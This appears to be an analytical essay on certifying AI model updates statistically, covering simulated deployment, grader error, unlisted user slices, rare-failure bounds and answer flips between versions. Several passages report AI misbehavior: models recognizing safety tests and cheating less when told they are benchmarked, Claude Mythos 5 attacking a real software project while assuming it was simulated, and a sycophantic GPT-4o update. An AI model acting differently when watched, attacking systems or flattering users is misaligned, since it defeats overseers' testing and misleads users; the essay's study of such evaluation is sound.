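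For certification, it matters more whether an upper bound based on the simulation would have held. If the simulation used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations in the study, the usual calculation gives a 95% upper bound for each of the 20 categories. GPT-5.4's real rate was above that bound in about nine of them, while chance alone would explain about one.

To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect a difference in the software that generated the replies, and have since removed it. Changes in what users asked mattered less, although misbehavior rates typically varied more within a release than from one release to the next.

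Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services that change. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools, and gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network access. When asked to pick the real run from a pair, GPT-5.4 chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce. Outside auditors, who have no access to private logs, can use public conversations instead, but the average error was larger, at 2.4-fold with conversations from 2023 and 2024 compared with 1.75-fold with recent private ones.

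### What 700,000 conversations can miss

The detectable rate of 0.003% in the third hypothesis depends on the search never overlooking a kind of misbehavior that appears at least ten times. A misbehavior with a rate of 0.00286% appears 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations and has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Williams and colleagues could check the search on only one real case, calculator hacking. The search would have found it in the simulation of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

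A detectable rate of 0.003% is stricter than the company's limit of 0.01%, but it applies to all traffic combined. In a slice with 1% of the traffic, 20 occurrences would mean a failure rate of 0.29%, almost 29 times the limit. A failure exactly at the limit in that slice would appear 0.7 times on average, and about half of such samples would not contain it. Even if the company knew which failure to look for, 7,000 clean conversations from the slice would bound the failure's rate at only about 0.043%. Sampling from the slice alone solves the problem if the slice has produced enough conversations. Failures that do not occur on any recorded request stay hidden however large the sample is.

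### When most flags are false

The study uses the same grader to score simulated and real replies, so close agreement between the two flag rates shows that the simulation predicts how often the grader will flag real replies. That rate may differ from how often the model misbehaves.

For rare failures the difference can be very large. Suppose a judge, meaning a model that grades answers, catches 90% of serious failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good answers. If the real failure rate is $p$,

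$$\text{flag rate} = 0.9\,p + 0.001\,(1-p).$$

If 1 in 10,000 answers is a failure, a million answers contain 100 failures. The judge flags 90 of them, along with about 1,000 good answers, so about 92% of its flags are false and the flag rate is about 11 times the failure rate.

If the judge wrongly flags 0.10% of good responses, a candidate that never fails would collect about 30 flags in 29,956 requests and fail the zero-failure test. False flags also make it harder to compare versions. If the failure rate doubled, the flag rate would rise only from 10.9 to 11.8 per 10,000, so ruling out a doubling takes about 1.7 million requests per version, instead of the 124,000 needed with an error-free judge. If the candidate's writing style raised the false-flag rate from 0.10% to 0.12%, that would add about twice as many flags as a real doubling of the failure rate.

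The 0.1% is an illustration, and some graders wrongly flag fewer replies. The extremism grader used by Williams and colleagues flagged 4.6 replies per 100,000, so at most that many were false flags. But a low flag rate does not show how many failures the grader missed.

Anthropic faced the problem when it searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude had to review them all to find four incidents, or about 2.3 million flagged transcripts per incident. An earlier, narrower search had missed the transcripts that contained one of the four.

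### Correcting the judge with human labels

The usual remedy is to have people grade a random subsample and use their grades to correct the judge. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends a method called prediction-powered inference. The judge grades all $N$ answers, with $J_i = 1$ for a flag, and people grade $n$ of them, with $H_i = 1$ for a failure. The corrected failure rate is

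$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(H_i - J_i).$$

The first term is the judge's flag rate, and the second is its average error on the answers that people checked. According to the paper, the correction is still needed when the judge and people agree closely. For many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding is highest when agreement is almost perfect. A very consistent judge that slightly favors one version will give a precise but wrong result.

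The correction requires many human labels when failures are rare. The judge in the example makes only about one error per 1,000 answers, so measuring its errors well means checking a great many answers. Estimating the failure rate with a standard error of 0.3 in 10,000 would take about 1.1 million human labels, even if the judge graded unlimited answers. Without the judge, people would need to label only about 111,000 randomly chosen answers. A refined version of the method gives an uninformative judge less weight, but even the best weight would reduce the 111,000 by only 7%. The paper's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its grades and human grades is at least 0.4, and too poor to use below 0.2. This judge's squared correlation is only 0.07, even though it is right 99.9% of the time.

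People could check only the answers the judge flags. For a candidate at the limit, the judge would flag about 33 answers in each slice, or 1,300 in all, which at two minutes each would take 44 hours to check instead of 40,000. This review would remove false flags but would not find failures the judge missed. To allow for a judge that catches 90% of failures, the company would raise the number of clean requests per slice from 29,956 to about 33,300.

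The company would still have to show that the judge catches 90% of failures. Random answers contain too few failures to test this, so the company has to test the judge on known failures. If the judge catches 29 out of 29, the company can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of failures of that kind. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly checked a monitor that detects cheating against examples people had found, and it still presents its counts as lower bounds. Failures that people have already noticed may be easier to catch than the ones a new candidate will produce.

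### Repeated prompts and shared sources

Perfect grading would not help if the graded answers mostly repeated one another. Take the earlier case in which one request in 1,000 can cause a serious failure, and the candidate fails on such a request 10% of the time. The company could obtain 30,000 results in any of these ways:

| Different requests | Runs of each | Chance that a candidate at the limit shows no failure |
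|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 | 5% |
| 3,000 | 10 | 14% |
| 300 | 100 | 74% |

In the last row, most samples contain no risky request, and running safe requests a hundred times each cannot reveal a failure. With ten runs per request, the company would need about 4,600 different requests, or 46,000 results, to bring the chance back to 5%.

Requests that share a source, such as one customer's template, have a similar effect. Kaur's correction for this requires the correlation between requests from the same source, which can't be estimated from a test with no failures because there is no way to see whether failures cluster. A cautious company would therefore count sources instead of requests and take one request from each of 29,956 users, though some slices may not have that many users.

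### Models that recognize a test

Unlike ordinary software, language models can often recognize a test and may then behave differently. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every kind of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones on this and two other measures, which is a strong argument for testing with them. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognize tests.

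AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a test of a newer model, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and even a model that believes it may behave no differently. cheema distinguishes awareness of a test from a change in behavior, and notes that under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude may be aware of a test but should behave the same with or without one.

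Experiments on whether awareness of being tested changes behavior have had mixed results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempts them to cheat, with or without an opening line that identified it as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. If the figures are right, comparing the two versions on the labeled task would show a 46-point improvement, twice the 23 points on the unlabeled one. Running both versions on the same inputs would not remove this error, because Fable 5.2 reacts to the label much more than Fable 5.1.

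Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. A company therefore can't assume that models always do better in its tests than in deployment, or correct all its test results by the same factor.

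The damage to a clean result depends on how much recognition changes the candidate's behavior. Suppose a candidate recognizes a share $r$ of its test requests, and on those fails at only a fraction $k$ of its usual rate. A clean test of $n$ requests then bounds the real failure rate at about

$$\frac{3}{n\,(1-r+rk)}.$$

If recognition has no effect, $k$ is 1 and 29,956 clean requests give the usual bound of 1 in 10,000. If the candidate recognizes 96% of the requests and never fails on those, the bound is 25 in 10,000. If recognition cuts failures as much as the extra line cut Fable 5.2's cheating, the bound is about 4 in 10,000. Testing more requests lowers all these bounds but does not show which one applies.

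Failures are still informative when a model suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project during an AISI test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in reruns that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence anyway. Good behavior is harder to interpret, because a model may behave well only when it suspects a test. Newer models did better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

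### What would settle the question

Much of this dispute depends on how far real failure rates can exceed tested ones, which companies could measure. If the real rate in a slice were never more than three times the tested rate, about 90,000 test requests per slice without a failure would be enough to account for the difference. If the real rate could be 21 times the tested rate, it would take about 630,000.

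To check whether test results predict behavior in deployment, a company would record an upper bound on each slice's failure rate before each release, then compare it with the failure rate in a random sample of real use. With 40 slices and five releases, it would have 200 comparisons, and the deployment rate should exceed a 95% bound in no more than about ten of them. But a faulty simulation or a biased judge would affect many slices at once, so a few releases would not be enough, even with many slices in each. The company would also have to make these comparisons for failures as rare as the ones it wants to rule out. Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about a quarter of its value takes about 160,000 real uses per slice.

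The company would also run both versions on the same requests, with and without signs of a test, and hide known failures among the answers the judge grades. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation as a current method, so forecasts for later models could supply part of the evidence. If the bounds held in each slice over many releases, certification would have the support it now lacks. If they kept failing after engineers had fixed the simulated environment, a company would have good reason not to rely on a clean test when deciding whether to release a candidate.

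## Slices that nobody listed

Even a test that predicted deployment perfectly would cover only the 40 slices on the company's list. Suppose the candidate gives a dangerous dose in 1% of its answers to Swahili questions about medicine for infants, and these questions make up 0.5% of medical questions in Swahili. The failure rate in the listed slice is then 0.5 in 10,000, half the limit, so the candidate should pass there. But parents who ask these questions would get serious failures 100 times as often as the limit allows.

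A list can miss a problem even if it includes every relevant attribute. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population divided equally by race and gender, and a system that approves only black men and white women. The system approves half of each gender and half of each race, so checking race and gender separately would find nothing wrong, even though it rejects every black woman and every white man.

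### How fast slices multiply

The obvious remedy is to list the combinations. Ten yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the user is a child or has attached a file, give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ full combinations. If a slice may also ignore some attributes, each attribute has three settings (yes, no or either), which gives $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible slices.

A longer list still does not require a stricter test in each slice, but each slice needs its own 29,956 requests without a failure, or about 31 million for 1,024 slices. A candidate that fails once in 10 million requests would pass in all 1,024 slices about 5% of the time, compared with 89% for 40 slices.

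If the 1,024 combinations were equally common, each would receive about 0.1% of the traffic. A company that samples from all its traffic needs about 30 million uses to get 30,000 from a slice of that size. It can avoid this by sampling from the slice directly, but only if it knows the slice exists. Many combinations are also much rarer than average. If each of the ten attributes applied to one user in ten, independently of the others, all ten would apply to one user in 10 billion. Partial pooling can use evidence from similar slices to help assess a small one, but someone has to define the slice first.

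### Every subgroup above a given size

A company can make a promise about slices it has never thought of if it sets a minimum size. A slice cannot contain more failures than the whole of the traffic, so if it receives a share $a$ of all requests,

$$p_s \le \frac{p_{\text{all}}}{a}.$$

Thirty million random requests with no failures put the overall failure rate below 1 in 10 million. Every slice with at least 0.1% of the traffic then fails less than once in 10,000 uses, whether or not anyone has named it. Certifying all of these slices takes no more data than certifying a single 0.1% slice from random traffic.

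But almost no candidate could pass. A candidate that fails once in 100,000 uses in every slice is ten times safer than the limit, but it would produce about 300 failures in 30 million requests. The inequality has to allow for all 300 belonging to one small slice. Such a slice always exists, because someone can define it as the requests that failed. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier could be accused of unfairness to the people it misclassifies, so they consider only groups that an auditor can define from people's attributes.

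With that restriction, adding groups takes little extra data, provided that small groups count for less. Kearns and colleagues limit the product of a group's size and its gap from the average:

$$\text{size} \times \text{gap} \le \gamma.$$

To check a limit like this, the company could estimate the share of all traffic that belongs to a given slice and goes wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 3.7 million random requests are enough to estimate this to within 0.1 percentage points for 40 slices at once. For 1,024 slices, it would need 5.3 million, only 44% more, because the sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of slices. A finite sample can even cover infinitely many slices if their definitions are simple enough. But with $\gamma = 0.001$, the limit allows a gap of 1 point in a slice with 10% of the traffic, 10 points in a slice with 1%, and 100 points in a slice with 0.1%,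 so it doesn't protect the smallest slices at all.

The worst group can be hard to find even with enough data. Kearns and colleagues prove that the search is computationally hard in the worst case, including for simple kinds of groups. In practice, an auditor can train an ordinary model to predict errors from the attributes and examine the group it picks out.

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, estimate the worst average error in any group of at least a chosen size. They predict the error rate for each combination of attributes, then average the highest predictions that together cover the chosen share of traffic, correcting for prediction mistakes. Suppose 1% of requests have an error rate of 40%, another 9% have a rate of 20%, and the rest have a rate of 5%. The worst tenth of the traffic then has an average error rate of 22%.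 The calculation also works in reverse. If the highest acceptable rate is 25%, every group with at least 4% of the traffic is acceptable, because the worst 4% combines the 1% of requests at 40% with another 3% at 20%, which averages 25%. They call this 4% a certificate of robustness. The method suits common mistakes, but after a test with no failures, the model that predicts error rates would have no failures to learn from.

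An auditor may also want to look at the results before deciding which groups to certify. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, allow this by calculating bounds that hold for all the groups at once. One of their examples uses artificial data and a forecasting method whose ranges should contain the right answer 90% of the time. The groups are 1,275 overlapping intervals of the input, which is a number from 0 to 5. The bounds get weaker as the groups get smaller. With 95% confidence, the ranges contain the right answer at least 83.0% of the time in every interval of length 2, and at least 80.2% in every interval of length 1.

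The uncertainty estimates come from resampling the test results many times, which does not work for very rare failures. If 30,000 results contain no failures, every resample will also contain none, so the method would wrongly give an uncertainty of zero.

### Searching for weak slices

Researchers have also built tools that search for weak slices automatically. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) explain in *BehaviorBox* that early tools relied on labels already attached to the data, while later ones grouped examples that a neural network represents in similar ways. Most look for places where a single model does badly, but BehaviorBox compares two models, which is closer to the company's problem. For each word in a large collection of text, it combines a numerical description of the context with the probability that each model gave the word. It then extracts recurring patterns and keeps those where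 the models clearly differ. The patterns can be as narrow as the word "were" in phrases like "if you were". Some reveal differences between models whose average scores are almost the same. However, the method measures how well each model predicts existing text, so it does not show which version gives safer answers.

*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) looks for regressions in AI systems that fix software bugs. It groups tests on which the existing version behaved similarly, runs a few tests from each group on the new version, and uses the new version's activity logs to rank the groups by how likely they are to have regressed. This found regressed groups sooner than checking them in random order. A ranking helps a company with little time, but it does not certify the groups left unchecked. Because the groups are based on the existing version's behavior, a fault introduced in the new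 version may be spread thinly over many of them.

People can also misread what a tool finds. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), 15 people looked at groups of photographs on which an object-detection model often failed and described where they thought it was weak. Their descriptions were correct more often for groups found by two discovery tools than for random selections of errors. However, a description that matched most of the photographs in a group was no more likely to be correct, and different people often described the same group differently.

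A search through many slices will usually turn up one that looks bad by chance. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a check called JANUS. It shuffles the labels that assign examples to a slice, to measure how large a difference in error rates chance alone can produce. Slices that stand out from the shuffled ones must then show a similar weakness on separate data. In a test with 160 questions about linked tables, Claude Haiku 4.5 made errors on 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others, and JANUS confirmed the pattern. It did not confirm any weak slices in samples from two public benchmarks.

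That second result is little evidence either way on whether the benchmarks contain weak slices. In simulations with samples of the same sizes, JANUS confirmed a real 5-to-15-point gap less than 10% of the time. It found gaps 80% of the time only when they were at least 36 points, or about 46 points in the smallest sample. A company that searches this way and finds nothing has ruled out only very large gaps.

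### Auditing with a strategy

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, study auditors who choose each test in light of earlier results. They set two hypotheses against each other:

- The model's hypothesis is that every slice above a minimum size scores at least as well as a threshold.
- The auditor's hypothesis is that, within a set budget of tests, the search will settle on slices that score below the threshold.

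An e-process measures the evidence against each of two hypotheses, that the model has no weak slice and that it has at least one. Rejecting the first shows that a weak slice exists, and rejecting the second means the model passes the audit.

Finding a weak slice can take very few questions. Suppose the threshold is 85% and the auditor bets that a slice scores only 75%. A wrong answer multiplies the auditor's money by 0.25/0.15, or 1.67, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.75/0.85, or 0.88. If the slice really scores 50%, the money reaches 20 times the stake after about 16 questions on average. This fits a simulation by Zhou and colleagues, in which an auditor who knew where to look could expose a system's weakness in chemistry with as few as 15 to 25 questions.

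Another audit examined a real system that extracts information about patients' lives, such as housing and drug use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement was below the 83% threshold in 11 of 28 categories. The auditor did not know the categories, yet learned to test the weak ones more often.

Passing a model takes longer. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can reliably pass a model before the auditor has used the whole budget, because the search might still find a problem. After that, the auditor needs at least 19 right answers in a row for a threshold of 85%, and at least 29,956 for the company's threshold of 99.99%, the same minimum as for the zero-failure test.

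Even then, passing shows only that the search had not settled on a bad slice. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing amounts to robustness if the auditor is strong enough to eventually find a weak slice whenever one exists, and if the budget grows without limit. In practice, budgets are finite and auditors may be weak. In the simulations, auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed models that had a weak slice, and Zhou and colleagues warn against treating such a pass as proof of robustness.

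A company could plant weak slices and measure how many its auditor finds. If the auditor finds 90% of them within its budget, a candidate with a similar weakness would still pass up to about 15% of the time, 10% because the search misses the slice and up to 5% by chance. Rare failures are harder to find than the ones in these experiments. If a slice fails once in 1,000 requests, ten times the company's limit, the other 999 requests give the auditor no hint of where to look next.

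### Failures of a kind not yet seen

A company could estimate how likely the next request is to produce a type of failure it has never seen, instead of searching for the worst slice. One way is to use the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of observations.

Suppose 10,000 test requests produce 25 failures of nine types. Three types account for 19 of the failures, and the other six types appear once each. The estimated chance that the next request produces a new type is

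$$\frac{6}{10{,}000} = 0.06\%.$$

To see why, imagine removing one of the 10,000 requests at random and treating it as the next to arrive. Its failure would be new to the company only if the request were one of those six.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea from situations that a test never covered to those it covered too rarely. If the minimum is set at 29,956 requests per situation, its measure would give the share of traffic that the company has not tested enough to certify.

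The Good-Turing estimate is not an upper bound, because it would be zero if every type in the example had appeared at least twice. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses e-processes to calculate an upper bound that stays valid however often a developer checks it. An e-process tracks the money of a gambler who bets that the chance of a new type is below some level. The gambler gains a little on every request that brings no new type and loses money on every one that does. The chance of a new type can only fall during testing, because each discovery removes a type from the unseen ones, so a bound that held earlier also holds later. Li and colleagues divide the money among bets that begin at different times to limit the losses from early discoveries.

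A test of the method used 4,961 real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge and a clustering program sorted the failures into 538 categories. As sessions were drawn at random, the chance that the next one would show a new category fell from about 15% to below 10%. The bound held throughout the first 3,000 draws in 97.3% of trials, against a target of 95%. Showing that the chance had fallen below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. The company's limit of 1 in 10,000 is a thousand times smaller than 10%, and the method would need at least about 30,000 requests without a new type of failure to show that the limit was met.

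The result also depends on what counts as a new kind of failure. Sorting the same failures another way gave 451 categories, and coarser categories would leave fewer unseen kinds of failure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their bound doesn't account for severity, so a new way of deleting a customer's database counts the same as a new way of misnaming a file.

### When the new failures share a slice

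A low overall failure rate can hide a high rate in one slice. Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests will produce a new type of failure. If these failures are spread evenly, every slice has one per 10,000 requests. If they all occur in one of the company's 40 equally busy slices, that slice has 40 per 10,000. If they all occur in an unlisted slice with 0.1% of the traffic, one in ten requests in that slice will fail.

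Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, object that a total does not distinguish many extremely rare types from a single moderately common one. They therefore bound the most common type that has not yet appeared. If there are $M$ possible types, a simple version of the bound after $n$ requests is

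$$\frac{\ln(M/\alpha)}{n}.$$

With 1,000 possible types, it takes about 99,000 requests to be 95% confident of seeing every type that makes up at least 1 in 10,000 requests. This is more than the 29,956 needed for a single type because each of the 1,000 types could be missed.

This separates failures by type but not by the users they affect. A type that occurs once in 10,000 requests overall could still affect one request in ten in a small slice. To rule that out, the company would have to measure how often each type occurs within each slice, which again requires a list of slices.

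### What a company can fairly promise

Zhang and colleagues leave undiscovered slices out of their guarantee, and there is a good argument for this. Nobody can keep a promise about every group a critic might later define from the failures. If a company names its slices before testing, outsiders can check whether it kept its promise.

But the company also writes the list, and it may leave out a slice because it expects trouble there or because it overlooked it. If the system gives a parent a dangerous dose for an infant, the harm is the same whether or not infants were on the list.

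The critic's slice is unfair because its definition depends on the candidate's mistakes. "Swahili questions about medicine for infants" is a reasonable slice even if someone thinks of it only after release, because anyone can tell which requests belong to it without seeing the answers. If a search turns up a slice like this, the company should test it again on fresh requests. If the failure rate in that test is above the limit, the company should respond as it would for a listed slice.

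The company could therefore go beyond a fixed list by publishing a set of attributes and a minimum size, and promising that no slice of at least that size built from those attributes exceeds the limit. For smaller slices, it could promise to search for weak ones, report how often its search finds planted faults, and add any weak slice it discovers to the list. A longer list would make it reject more good updates. With ten more slices, a candidate that fails once in a million uses would pass the zero-failure test in every slice 22% of the time, down from 30%.

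## Whether evidence from one version counts for the next

A company must certify each new version, and it may release updates faster than it can gather evidence. Suppose a slice receives 10,000 uses a month and a new version comes out every month. If each release resets the count, live use can never supply the 29,956 failure-free uses needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If evidence carries over, three months without a failure are enough. Busier slices have the same problem with rarer failures. At a million uses a month, it takes three months without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a million.

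Combining failure-free uses from different versions limits only the versions' average failure rate. After twelve versions with 10,000 failure-free uses each, that average is below about 1 in 40,000. But only 10,000 of those uses were of the newest version, and they are compatible with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000.

### What the old record is worth

Let $r$ be the incumbent's rate of serious failures in a slice and $b$ the share of requests that the incumbent handled safely and the candidate does not. The candidate's rate $p$ is then at most

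$$p \le r + b.$$

Suppose the incumbent has handled a million requests in the slice without a serious failure, so that $r$ is below about 3 in a million. To stay within 1 in 10,000, the company must show that $b$ is below 97 in a million, which takes about 30,900 clean requests, slightly more than testing the candidate alone would take. The incumbent's clean record therefore doesn't reduce the testing required unless the company also knows something about how much the update changed.

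Such knowledge can greatly reduce the number of requests the company needs to test. If the company were certain that the candidate behaves differently on only 1% of requests, and could tell which ones, about 310 clean requests from that 1% would be enough. That assumption might be realistic if the update only changed the instructions for one type of request, but it is much harder to defend after retraining, which can alter any answer.

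A company could also count each clean use of the old version as a fraction of a clean use of the new one. With a million clean uses of the old version, a weight of 3% counts as 30,000 clean requests, so the candidate would pass without any testing. A weight of 0.3% counts as 3,000, a tenth of the requirement. Conservative Bayesian inference could start from a belief about how much of the old evidence carries over, but the company would still have to justify that belief with data on its own updates.

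### How many answers change

The usual measure of change is the negative flip rate, the share of all tested inputs that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020). They compared two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting points. Both were right 78.3% of the time, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. If each network alone was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would give a negative flip rate of 5.2% and leave average accuracy unchanged. Even replacing AlexNet, an early network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 gave a negative flip rate of about 3%.

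Later studies of language models have reported rates from about 2% to over 60%, but they do not all measure the same thing. Some divide by all answers, others only by those that the old version got right. The table gives both figures for several updates:

| Update | Task | Newly wrong, % of all answers | Newly wrong, % of previously right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, retrained | Labeling images | 5.2 | 6.6 |
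| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | Multiple-choice language test | 10.3 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School mathematics | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Hard multiple-choice questions | 12 | 29 |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Grading search results | 28 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | Grading search results | 2.3 | 5 |

The Llama figures come from *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), which also reports flips of "up to more than 60%". That figure appears to come from summaries. *MUSCLE* counted a flip whenever a summary's word overlap with a reference text dropped. If two versions write equally good summaries in different words, about half of the new ones will score lower by chance. In the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, 49% of summaries scored lower, while the average score hardly changed. On multiple-choice and mathematics questions, where an answer is either right or wrong,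 flip rates ranged from 2% to 12%.

The Qwen figures come from *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026). The same update turned 2.6% of previously right answers wrong on one test and 29% on another, so a flip rate measured in one slice is a poor guide to the rate in another. In the paper's most extreme case, an updated Mistral model failed 248 (55%) of the 449 competition mathematics problems that the old version had solved. Those 248 problems are only about 5% of the full set of 5,000, and the new version solved slightly more problems overall.

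Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, gave successive models identical instructions for grading how well passages answer search queries. With GPT-5 Mini, they report that 28% of grades changed from correct to wrong. They describe this as a share of its predecessor's correct grades, but accuracy fell from about 58% to 37%, which is more than that reading allows, so the 28% must be a share of all grades. The new model therefore got wrong nearly half of what the old one had got right. Instructions that split each judgment into several questions cut the 28% to 11.5%.

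Only 2.3% of the grades became wrong between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, which were released within a few months of each other. A developer making small changes therefore has a better case for carrying evidence over than one replacing the whole model. But even 2.3% is large compared with the company's limit. If one flip in 200 were a serious failure, the update would add 1.15 serious failures per 10,000 uses. None of these studies measured how often a flip is that serious.

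The models in that study were acting as judges. If the company updates the model that judges its system's answers, a change in the failure count may come from the new judge rather than the new version of the system. To compare a new version with an old record, the company would have to keep the old answers and regrade them with the new judge.

Developers can reduce flips through training. Yan and colleagues trained a new network to stay close to the old one on images the old one had labeled correctly. This cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4% and raised the overall error rate by only 0.2 points. Echterhoff and colleagues used a related method on Llama 2 and cut flips on the multiple-choice language test from 10.3% to 6.1%, while accuracy rose. Such training makes the old version's record more relevant, though neither study checked whether it preserves safe behavior on very rare requests.

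### Predicting which answers will get worse

If a company could tell which answers an update would spoil, it could retest only those and keep the old evidence for the rest. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs in five updates of small open models, using six sets of questions for each. They tested the new model's confidence in its answer and several measures of how far the update had shifted the model's probabilities or internal activity. They scored each sign by how often it ranked a spoiled answer as riskier than a preserved one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect sign scores 1.

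On hard multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85. But that test included only questions the old model had answered correctly, and a company would not know which live requests meet that condition. When all questions were included, the scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Measures that compared the two versions added useful information more often on code and harder mathematics, but the best measure varied from update to update. Combining several measures rarely improved on the best one alone.

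Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In their three examples, the better sign caught 40%, 31% and 29% of the flips. Accuracy clearly rose only in the last example, because the old model also brings back mistakes that the new one had corrected. They chose the signs after seeing the results, so a company choosing in advance might do worse. A filter that misses 60% of the flips may still improve a service, but the remaining requests can't be treated as unchanged.

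### Faults that passed the checks

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI wrote that its standard tests had looked good and that a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the favorable numbers. User feedback after the release revealed the fault.

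The good record of earlier versions would have been misleading about this update, because they had behaved acceptably partly because of something it altered. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thought that the update's changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Evidence can go out of date even when the model stays the same. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude to three faults in the systems that run it. One fault sent some requests to servers configured for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's tests missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

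*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual comparison of Claude models in which database code from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests an unannounced change to the servers, but a single failure could also be ordinary variation between answers. Its other findings are easier to interpret. One model wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. Either change could break a customer's software even if the answer were otherwise correct.

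A company that reuses evidence from an earlier version should therefore record that the evidence applies to the whole service, including the servers, instructions and filters, not just the model's name. It should treat a change to any of them as a possible reason to test again.

### What driving fleets have recorded

Driverless taxis have a much larger record of failures in a system whose software keeps changing. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same cities. It adjusts the human rates for the areas where its cars drive, and adjusts the injury figures for crashes that people never report. The method follows peer-reviewed work by Waymo's researchers, including a 2024 comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention*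 covering 7.1 million miles.

Over the whole distance, Waymo had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. The counts of serious crashes below follow from its published rates. The last column gives the 95% upper bound on Waymo's serious-crash rate, taking the human rate as exactly known:

| City | Million miles | Injury crashes, compared with humans | Serious crashes expected of humans | Serious crashes, Waymo | Upper bound, % of human rate |
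|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | −71% | 9.5 | 1 | 50 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | −90% | 33 | 2 | 19 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | −65% | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Austin | 21.1 | −84% | 3.6 | 0 | 84 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | −87% | 1.9 | 0 | 160 |
| All five | 271.3 | −82% | 58 | 3 | 13 |

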